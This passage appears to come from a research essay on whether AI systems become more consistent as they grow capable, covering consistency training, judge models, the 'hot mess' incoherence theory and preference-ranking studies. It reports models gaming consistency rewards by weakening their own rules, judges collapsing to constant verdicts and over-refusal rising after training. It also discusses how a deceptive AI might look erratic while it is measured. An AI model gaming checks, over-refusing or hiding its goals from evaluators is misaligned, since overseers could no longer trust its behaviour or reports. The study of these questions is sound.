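The consistency term needs *L* because it has trivial solutions on its own. In the log-loss example, the pairs 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.6 and 0.4 all add up to one, so *φ* gives them all a perfect score. A model could satisfy the term by answering 0.5 to everything.

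The term can also make a correct answer worse. Suppose the model correctly gives A a probability of 0.6 but also gives not-A a probability of 0.6. A penalty on the gap between their sum and one would push both answers down equally, to 0.5. The model would then be coherent, but its first answer would now be wrong and its second would be only half corrected. With the log loss included, only 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy both parts of the objective.

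In the annotators' case, reproducing the cycle lowers the prediction loss, but the consistency term penalises it, so the value of *λ* determines whether the model keeps the cycle. The developer has to decide how far the model should depart from the annotators' judgments to get a consistent ranking, and there may be no correct answer.

As an alternative to training for consistency and helpfulness together, Pres and colleagues suggest adding consistency training after helpfulness training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Neither approach guarantees that the model settles on the better of two conflicting answers. The position paper mentions experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had set up to study the problem.

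The paper also discusses how larger general-purpose models trained on more data have often made hand-built structure obsolete, such as networks designed to treat a shifted image like the original. Consistency penalties might become obsolete too if scale eventually produces the same consistency without them. The paper argues that its method should fit large-scale training better than the older designs did, because it constrains a model's outputs and leaves the architecture alone. This is a reasonable hope, but it doesn't show that the penalties will still be needed.

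### Coins and refusal rules

*Self-CTRL* tests whether a penalty can make a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour. In the first experiment, Pres and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and a hidden bias. The training data included long strings of heads and tails for every coin and, for 50 of them, a short program that stated the probability of heads.

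After this ordinary training, the model could imitate the flips of coins whose programs it had never seen, but it couldn't state their biases. For example, it might produce heads 80% of the time for a coin but be unable to report the 80%. The researchers measured this with R², which is 1 if every stated bias matches the target and 0 if the model does no better than giving the average bias for every coin. On 40 of the coins whose programs it hadn't seen, the model's stated biases scored −0.23 against its own flips, which is worse than giving the average.

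The researchers then added consistency training on these 40 coins. The model wrote ten candidate programs for a coin, and each program's reward depended on how well it predicted flips the model had produced. The reward did not use the coin's true bias. On the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 against the model's own flips, and from −0.40 to 0.60 against the true biases.

Another ten coins were used to test for transfer. The model had seen their flips but had not been trained to describe them. The R² of its answers against its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so the training improved answers to questions it had never included. This is evidence against the strict claim, though with only ten coins the exact figures could easily be off. The new questions also differed from the old ones only in the coin's name.

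The researchers also trained a comparison model in the ordinary way, giving it the correct programs for 90 coins and only flips for the same last ten. On those ten it scored 0.62 against its own flips and 0.69 against the truth, about the same as the model with consistency training (0.64 and 0.63). So training on correct answers and training with a consistency reward generalize to new coins about equally well. The advantage of the consistency reward is that it works when the developer doesn't have the correct answers.

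The second experiment used requests that a chatbot might refuse. The model stated its rule for handling a category of request, such as those about privacy, and separately responded to requests in that category. Eight copies of the model, each told to judge from a different ethical standpoint, decided whether each response followed the stated rule. The researchers trained one version of the model to change its rules, another to change its responses, and a third to change both.

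The researchers kept two of the ten categories, hate speech and requests involving vulnerable audiences, out of training. Agreement between the model's rules and its responses rose on these categories too. For an outside judgement, the researchers gave the rules to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it write new requests near the boundary between what the rules prohibited and what they allowed. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it should refuse. After training on its rules, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of the requests the rules allowed.

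These are large gains, but some of them came from weakening the model's rules. In one example, a user wanted help screening university applicants for "cultural fit", including signs that minority applicants might struggle with traditional values. The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After training on its rules, the model still offered to help, but this no longer contradicted its rule, which had stopped covering discrimination and now ruled out only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives.

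In another example, the new rule for requests about AI identity and human control was to refuse to explain how to hack credit card systems. The rule has almost nothing to do with that category, but the judges gave it a perfect consistency score when the model wrote a policy putting an AI assistant in charge of a company's priorities. In earlier attempts, the model often said it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. The researchers had to add structured questions, extra rewards and the panel of judges to get rules specific enough to be useful.

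Training the responses had a more desirable effect. On HarmBench, a test of whether models can be induced to do harmful things, the rate of successful attacks fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. But comparing rules with responses may not have been necessary for all of this. When Gemini wrote the requests, a model whose responses were judged one at a time, without any stated rule, did slightly better than the model given consistency training on its responses. The researchers suggest that models may already have some usable knowledge of their own standards.

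### Rewarding answers that agree

One customer might ask a bank's chatbot how to close a savings account, and another might ask how to shut one down. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes an attempt to make the answers to such pairs of questions match. The systems it studies search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Rewording a question can change which documents the search finds, but the models also gave different answers when the documents stayed the same.

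In training, the model answered six wordings of each question four times each. The researchers rewarded each answer for sharing words with answers to the other wordings. They also rewarded accuracy on questions with short factual answers. On open-ended questions, they instead penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

They compared this with ordinary imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce a reference answer for every wording. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model scored consistency by judging whether answers to different wordings gave the same information. Accuracy is the share of exact matches for short answers and the share that a language model judged correct for long ones.

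| Question set | Answers | Accuracy (%): original / imitation / agreement reward | Consistency (%): original / imitation / agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Short | 56 / 24 / 77 | 77.8 / 58.2 / 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | Short | 37 / 40 / 45 | 62.5 / 70.5 / 73.6 |
| 2Wiki | Short | 28 / 33 / 39 | 65.5 / 66.2 / 77.8 |
| MuSiQue | Short | 8 / 22 / 23 | 48.2 / 69.3 / 72.3 |
| ELI5 | Long | 74 / 51 / 78 | 62.8 / 40.8 / 72.7 |
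| Natural Questions | Long | 61 / 22 / 59 | 53.2 / 36.2 / 59.3 |

With imitation, consistency and accuracy rose together on three question sets and fell together on three others, as we would expect if consistency is a by-product of accuracy. Imitation made the model less consistent on both sets of open-ended questions, even though it had seen the same reference answer for every wording of a question. Its answers to these questions did use more of the words in the reference answers, so this result partly depends on the judge being reliable.

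The agreement reward improved consistency on all six sets. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 61% to 59%, so more correct answers can't explain the gain in consistency there. The accuracy reward also contributed on the short-answer sets. A further experiment tested the two rewards separately and together on TriviaQA questions, using Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The consistency score was 79.0% with the agreement reward alone, 75.0% with the accuracy reward alone, and 81.8% with both. Accuracy was also highest with both, at 60% exact matches compared with 54% for the accuracy reward alone. So a penalty for disagreement can help a model get answers right, perhaps because it stops the model from treating each wording as a new problem.

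The researchers also trained a model on one of the two open-ended sets and tested it on the other. Its consistency still improved, and its accuracy stayed close to the original model's. The gains therefore extend beyond the training questions, but only to similar ones, since the questions in both sets call for a few sentences of explanation. A model that has learned to give similar answers to reworded questions may be no better at avoiding preference cycles.

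### Fifty-seven rules at once

Developers increasingly use one model to judge whether another has followed a set of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six such judges assess 500 conversations against 57 short rules based on OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. They presented all the rules together and asked whether the AI had broken any, then asked about each rule in a separate request. A judge that finds a violation of any single rule should also report one when given the full set.

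The judges often failed to do this. For example, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all the rules. Across the six judges, the two methods gave different verdicts for roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and for 40% to 80% when there were 57.

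Some of these differences might be reasonable, since lawyers also read a rule in light of the rules around it. But the judges became more lenient about nearly everything, including rules that OpenAI treats as absolute. When a judge had to write down a verdict on each rule before giving its overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. So the judges could combine verdicts correctly within a single response. The contradictions were between responses to separate requests, and there is little reason for ordinary training to compare those.

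Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, to make its overall verdicts match the ones that its separate verdicts implied. On 500 new conversations, the rate of inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the judge's overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so the judge became more consistent mostly by changing its overall verdicts, as intended. It also reasoned for longer, using about 2,200 tokens per overall verdict, up from 1,600. It may therefore have partly learned to check the rules more carefully, which could be useful elsewhere. But the new conversations came from the same three collections as the training conversations, so the result doesn't show how far the improvement would extend beyond those collections.

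The same training also substantially reduced inconsistency in Qwen3-8B, a smaller judge, but the model almost stopped answering "no" when asked whether the AI had broken the rules as a whole. The training changed 81.6% of its overall verdicts.

With 57 rules, a judge can be very consistent by always answering "yes" when asked whether a conversation breaks any of them. Suppose that a judge, looking at one rule at a time, finds a violation in 5% of cases, and that its verdicts on different rules are independent. The chance that it finds no violations in a conversation is 0.95 to the power of 57, or about 5%, so it will find at least one in about 95% of conversations. An overall verdict of "yes" would therefore match its single-rule verdicts about 95% of the time, even if it gave that verdict without reading the conversation. Qwen became consistent mainly by changing its overall verdict, since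 its single-rule verdicts changed much less. This left the overall verdict nearly useless for telling good responses from bad ones.

The fault may be in the single-rule verdicts. If a judge is too strict when given a single rule, training it to match those verdicts makes its overall verdicts too strict as well. Liao and colleagues point out that they could just as well have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the overall ones. Either approach would satisfy the consistency reward, so someone still has to decide which of the conflicting verdicts was better.

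### How far the gains spread

These results rule out the strictest version of the claim, because consistency also improved for coins, categories of request and conversations that the training had left out. But the new questions always closely resembled the old ones, so the results fit a weaker version, in which training improves consistency only on the kinds of question it covers. The results are also compatible with a broader effect that the experiments weren't designed to detect. For example, a model that learned to report the biases of coins might also have become better at keeping its promises.

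Before they turned to reinforcement learning, Liao and colleagues tried training models to imitate written examples of consistent reasoning, but the models tended to generalize poorly to new conversations. Because this attempt was preliminary, it is weak evidence that imitating consistent answers may teach a model different things than being rewarded for producing them.

Pres and colleagues hope for something much broader. They compare consistency training to instruction tuning, in which a model trained on a limited range of instructions learns to follow many other kinds. If consistency worked like this, a few well-chosen penalties might produce a model that avoided contradictions in general. *Self-CTRL*, by contrast, recommends its method as a targeted tool and doesn't claim that it could make a model consistent across all domains. It also warns that the method could miss behaviour that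 rarely shows up in training, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to find the requests that make a model break its own rules.

Consistency can also improve without any change to a model's weights, which is another problem for the strict claim. Liao and colleagues used an automated process to rewrite the 57 rules, adding statements about which rules take priority. With one rewritten version, 21.4% of the test conversations went from inconsistent to consistent for the same Gemma judge, and only 4.0% went the other way. Requiring a verdict on every rule cut GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency from 62.8% to 47.2%, but raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's from 44.2% to 50.2%.

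A supporter of the training-pressure view could reply that the judges followed the clearer instructions only because earlier training had taught them to follow instructions. This is probably true, but almost everything a language model does depends on its training in some way, including any reflection that leads it to correct itself. If all of this counts as training pressure, no behaviour could contradict the view. For the view to predict anything, its supporters have to say that consistency depends on pressure applied to similar questions, and specify in advance how similar the questions must be.

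## The view that capability can grow without coherence

Some researchers think an AI system can become far more capable while its goals and answers become no more consistent, or even less so. They doubt that AI systems will contradict themselves less as they improve, whether because capable agents repair themselves or because developers keep training them to be consistent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, defended the stronger claim in an essay on his website. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal so relentlessly that it destroyed everything else. People who fear this assume that the AI will be much more coherent than any person or institution. Humans seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they often sabotage their own plans or change their minds about what they want. And when language models misbehave, they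 are rarely pursuing a clear goal of their own. Their behavior often depends on chance or on small details of wording.

He called his alternative the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. His main theoretical reason is that serving a single utility function severely restricts behaviour, and he expects this restriction to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, while a company with ten thousand employees can do many things that conflict with each other.

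### A survey of intelligence and coherence

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, for a total of 60 entities. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis.

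In what Sohl-Dickstein describes as a pilot study, one group of people ranked entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The study measures opinions rather than behaviour, and although the people ranking intelligence largely agreed with one another, those ranking coherence often didn't.

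One reason may be that the question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from undermining itself. These don't always go together. Someone who wants to raise children, run a business and learn the cello is hard to describe with a simple goal, but may pursue all three without undermining themselves.

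Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the LessWrong version of the essay, suggested that people had ranked simplicity rather than coherence. An oak tree won't pull a lever to get water when it is dry, but it may still seem coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe. The commenter who gave this example also pointed out a problem with the list of organizations. Suppose organizations become well known by being clever or well coordinated. Those that are neither won't make the list, so the less coherent ones on it will tend to be clever, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organizations in general.

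The survey also doesn't show that incoherent agents are ineffective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the fraction falls from 50% to 20%, effective capability still rises from 50 to 200. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point with a parody in which amoebas reassure themselves that humans are too incoherent to be dangerous, although humans regularly kill amoebas, often by pouring bleach down the drain without thinking about them.

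### Learning about the world and learning about oneself

Another argument for this view starts from how people improve themselves. Someone who wants to get more done might study a useful subject, save money or get to know influential people. Someone who wants to resolve conflicts among their desires might spend a month away from work thinking about their past choices, or try unfamiliar activities to see which ones they enjoy. The first person is mostly learning about the world and the second about themselves. Both take time, so doing more of one can mean doing less of the other, and some people spend decades looking for inner harmony and accomplish little else.

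Language models may face a similar problem, because they acquire their habits in training before they can examine them. A model can be very useful even if nobody, including the model itself, could describe the overall pattern its habits form.

The obvious objection is that difficult tasks require coherence. An agent that spends six months designing a bridge has to make thousands of decisions that work toward the same result. If it changes its mind about the river every few days, it won't finish the design. AI companies want agents that can complete long projects, so they have a strong incentive to train this kind of coherence.

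This argument is convincing, but it only shows that a model's work on a single project has to be coherent. The same model could design a bridge flawlessly in one conversation and, in another, prefer charity A to B, B to C, and C to A. Experiments are needed to find out whether skill at long projects makes the rest of a model's behaviour more coherent.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

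Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to replace the survey's opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same question many times and compared their answers with the correct one. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. If it is right on some attempts and wrong on others, part of its error is variance. With a suitable way of scoring the answers,

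error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a test:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

It runs from 0%, when a model makes exactly the same mistakes on every attempt, to 100%, when its answers are right on average and all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes steadier. Here is an example with invented numbers:

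| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Large model, averaging ten attempts | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 13% |

The large model makes far less error than the small one, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high, only because its bias has fallen even faster than its variance. The large model is still more consistent when asked the same question twice. If we score answers by squared distance, the expected squared distance between two separate attempts is twice the variance, so it falls from 0.20 for the small model to 0.06 for the large one.

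The measure can also miss contradictions between answers to different questions. In the log-loss example, the correct probabilities that the event will and won't happen are 0.6 and 0.4. A model that always answers 0.7 and 0.5 is incoherent, because the two add up to more than one, but its error-incoherence is 0% because its answers never vary. Another model answers 0.5 and 0.5 in half of its conversations, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other half. Its error-incoherence is 100% because its answers are right on average, even though its two probabilities add up to one in every conversation.

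A model that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A has no variance either. If the choices are a matter of taste or values, there may be no correct answer to measure bias against, and then error-incoherence is undefined. So the study gives some evidence about how a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but very little about whether its beliefs or values contradict one another.

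### Errors on long tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench), and safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models answered each question at least 30 times. On the science questions, the Anthropic and OpenAI models could assign a probability to each option, so an unsure model could express its uncertainty every time instead of guessing.

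The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. It was also higher on software tasks where a model took more actions. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

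This comparison controls for how hard the question is, but the question's answer options could still explain the result. Perhaps only one wrong option looks plausible after brief thought, but a longer argument could lead to any of three. Suppose a model gets such a question right in 6 of 15 short attempts and chooses the same wrong option in the other nine. It also gets it right in 6 of 15 long attempts, but chooses each of the three wrong options three times. If we score answers by squared distance, error-incoherence is 40% for the short attempts and 60% for the long ones, though accuracy is the same. The difference would come from the question's options, and we would learn little about whether reasoning makes models less coherent.

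A more direct test is to make a model reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues did this by raising the reasoning budget, a setting developers provide for this purpose. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning may not be the reason that attempts that happen to run long tend to be less predictable. The evidence isn't decisive, because developers haven't published how these settings work, and a higher budget might also lead a model to check its work more often.

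The researchers reduced error-incoherence much more by averaging, which they call ensembling. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is easy for exam questions but often impossible for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

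### Errors in larger models

The evidence on scale is weaker. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. They sorted MMLU questions from easy to hard by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions but tended to be higher on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate on all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

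Results for Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 were broadly similar, except that Llama 3 showed no such rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper's summary emphasized the increases in incoherence even though larger models were equally or more coherent in most experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five question groups and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise.

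Hägele and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence for the claim that larger or more intelligent systems are often less coherent: results on the hardest questions, Sohl-Dickstein's survey, and an experiment with very small models. The survey adds little support, for the reasons its critics gave. The researchers revised their blog post about the study after the criticism, and in it they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. That description is fair, and an inconsistent relationship still counts against the idea that larger models' mistakes will automatically become more uniform.

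The experiment with very small models tested whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. The researchers wrote a program that moves in short steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. They trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the program's next step, then let each model take 2,048 steps using its own predictions. The models started from 4,096 different points, and a perfect model would have reached the bottom from all of them.

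Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM replies that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from competently walking towards some other point, so we can learn little from their failure about a powerful AI with the wrong goal. David Johnston, who defended parts of the study in the comments on RobertM's post, thinks the result is at least some evidence that models learn the right targets first, though he considers its strength an open question.

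Variance also has a slightly different meaning in this experiment, where it describes the scatter between walks from different starting points rather than between repeated attempts at one problem. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so a model starting from the same point would take the same path every time.

### Accidents and schemes

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures caused by incoherence to become more common relative to failures in which an AI competently pursues a goal that nobody trained it to have. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, leading to a meltdown. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, which would show up as bias.

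They offer two explanations for why this might happen. The first is that small random deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The second is that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems consistently optimize a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply to the second argument, which is that only a tiny fraction of possible systems write grammatical English, yet training reliably produces them. Companies are also putting considerable effort into building agents that can pursue goals over long periods.

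RobertM mainly objects that a high share of variance in a model's error shouldn't reassure anyone. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" in the study's sense, but it would hardly ever fail. Defenders of the study reply that this would still be good news, because if such a model did pursue a goal it shouldn't have, it probably wouldn't pursue the same one in every conversation. An AI secretly working towards its own goal would fail in a consistent direction and so count as biased, but only if the test caught it. RobertM notes that a deceptive AI could seem friendly and a little erratic while people were measuring it.

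Another commenter pointed out that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each option a third of the time, so a researcher who compared its choices across games would find a lot of variance.

In a reply to RobertM, a member of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. The team member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Johnston thinks the study gives extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, but that finding any way to study the question is worthwhile.

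Defenders of the study also argue that measurements are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments, because trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones. This is a good reason to repeat the measurements. The team did its research in summer 2025, so even the best models it tested are more than a year older than Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in Potash's study of probabilities. The results can't show whether newer models fail in the same way, especially on tasks much longer than exam questions.

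### Where accuracy can't help

Accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. Variance is part of the total error, so a model whose total error is 0.05 can't have a variance above 0.05, whatever its error-incoherence. A model with no error on a set of questions would have complete by-product consistency on them.

Capability can therefore grow furthest without coherence where errors remain large, as they may on very long projects, or where no answer is correct, as in the moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues used. A model could become excellent at physics and programming without changing any of its choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

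Error-incoherence can't show whether AI systems repair their own inconsistencies, because measuring it requires a correct answer to compare against. Researchers would instead have to compare weaker and stronger models on contradictions between different choices, and count the contradictions rather than their share of the error. They would also have to include models with the time and tools to examine their own answers. Sohl-Dickstein allows that sufficiently intelligent entities might study their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, and suggests that people may already do something like this when they form organizations with a mission. If intelligence and coherence began to rise together, he would treat it as a warning that AI systems might consistently pursue the wrong goals.

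## Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted contradictions among the choices of weaker and stronger language models. They found that preference cycles almost disappeared in the most capable models, and that a single set of scores predicted a model's choices better as capability increased. They concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they grow, and that some of the values are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

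Later studies also found that models' choices often fit a ranking closely. But they found faults that the 2025 tests would have missed, and they raise doubts about whether the rankings affect anything a model does outside a questionnaire.

### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

The researchers used 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked ten times, then swapped the options and asked ten more. If a model chose a horse over a kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, its rate of preferring the horse was 80%. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked a subset, concentrating on pairs where the model's preference was still unclear.

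They then fitted a utility model, which is a set of numerical scores that predicts a system's choices. Since models don't always give the same answer, each outcome's score varies randomly around an average. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average scores *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ, with variances *σ*ₓ² and *σ*ᵧ², the predicted rate is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Suppose the horse has an average score of 1.0 and the kayak 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18. The difference is 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, so the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time.

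The researchers tested how often the scores predicted the more frequent choice in pairs left out of the fitting. Across 18 open and 5 proprietary models, this accuracy rose steadily with scale. The chance that three randomly selected outcomes formed a preference cycle fell sharply, to below 1% in the largest models.

More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

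### What a low cycle rate means

The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. A model that flipped a coin for every choice would therefore produce cycles 25% of the time on average. A fall to below 1% is a large change, but it combines two improvements.

One reason a model may show fewer preference cycles is that it chooses more firmly. Mazeika and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of a cycle in sampled preferences, so hesitation raises it. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each at a rate of 90%. If we draw one answer for each pair, the answers form a cycle about 9% of the time. If the rates rise to 99%, the model's ranking stays the same, but cycles appear about 1% of the time.

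The other improvement is that the firm choices fit together. A model that chose firmly but at random would still have a cycle rate of 25%, so firmness alone can't explain the result. The most capable models seem to have something like a ranking. But a weak model with a high cycle rate may be indifferent to most of the outcomes. In that case, larger models may have gained preferences where smaller ones had none, rather than removed contradictions among existing preferences.

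### Choices that depend on the order

Mazeika and colleagues also argue that indifference explains why models sometimes change their choice when the options are reordered. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. GPT-4o may therefore answer "A" when it has no preference but must choose. Averaging the results from both orders counts each option as chosen 50% of the time in such cases, and it made the fitted scores much better at predicting other choices.

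This is a good explanation of the car example, and it suggests that some reversals are not real contradictions. But averaging can also produce a ranking that the model never followed. Suppose we ask a model which of two moral violations is worse, and its answers depend on the order in which we present them:

| How often the model judges | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
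| Cruelty worse than unfairness | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Unfairness worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In each order, the model's most frequent choices form a cycle. The two cycles run in opposite directions, so averaging the two orders gives a ranking with no cycle, in which cruelty is worst and disloyalty is least bad.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real models. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 to compare short stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm. They presented six groups of stories, from more to less severe, in two orders each, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

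In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles in only about 1 in 416 sets. But the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order changed the pattern of choices in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes could be as small as two neighbouring principles trading places, but others were much larger. For one group of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

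When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. The researchers call it an artifact of averaging. A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that averaging removes a model's tendency to favour one position and reveals its real preferences. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it averaged over different stories as well as different orders.

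### An inconsistency without a cycle

A model can also be inconsistent without any cycle in its majority choices. Suppose that it chooses

- the kayak over the horse 80% of the time,
- the horse over a pet parrot 70% of the time,
- the kayak over the parrot 60% of the time.

The majority choices fit a ranking of kayak, horse, parrot, but the rates are strange. If the kayak is somewhat better than the horse, and the horse somewhat better than the parrot, the gap between the kayak and the parrot should be the largest of the three. The model should therefore choose the kayak over the parrot most reliably, but it makes that choice least reliably.

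The rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that Chawla and colleagues applied to the choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Write *p*(A, B) for how often a system chooses A over B. If *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C) are both at least one half, the rule requires that

*p*(A, C) ≥ the larger of *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C).

Here the kayak would have to beat the parrot at least 80% of the time, so the rates fall short by 20 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model, a common method that gives each option a score and assumes equal noise for all, would predict about 90%.

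The accuracy test in *Utility Engineering* would miss this fault because it checks only which option the model chooses more often. Scores that rank the kayak first, the horse second and the parrot third would predict all three majority choices correctly. So a model can score 100% even when no single set of scores with equal noise comes close to fitting its choice rates.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether seven open models satisfied strong stochastic transitivity on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single ranking with equal noise could explain. They present this as a problem for earlier work that fits one set of scores, including *Utility Engineering*.

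The problem is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose the kayak's score averages 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the horse's is always 0.52, and the parrot's averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The kayak beats the horse 80% of the time and the horse beats the parrot 70% of the time, but the kayak beats the parrot only 75% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the model has one fixed ranking. The parrot's score is sometimes higher than both others, which limits how often even the best option can beat it.

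Unequal noise can't explain every violation either. Under the *Utility Engineering* formula, *p*(A, C) can fall below the larger of the other two rates but not below the smaller. So unequal noise can't produce the original example, where 60% is below both 70% and 80%, or a real cycle like the one Chawla and colleagues found between the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Their overall test doesn't separate these severe violations from the milder ones that unequal noise could explain.

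### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues' suggestion that a model follows several rankings could explain the kayak example. Suppose the model uses a different ranking on different occasions:

| Ranking, best first | How often the model uses it |
|---|---|
| Kayak, horse, parrot | 60% |
| Parrot, kayak, horse | 20% |
| Horse, parrot, kayak | 10% |
| Parrot, horse, kayak | 10% |

The kayak is above the horse in the first two rankings, which gives 80%. The horse is above the parrot in the first and third, which gives 70%. The kayak is above the parrot only in the first, which gives 60%. The model is consistent on every occasion, but no single ranking could produce all its choices combined.

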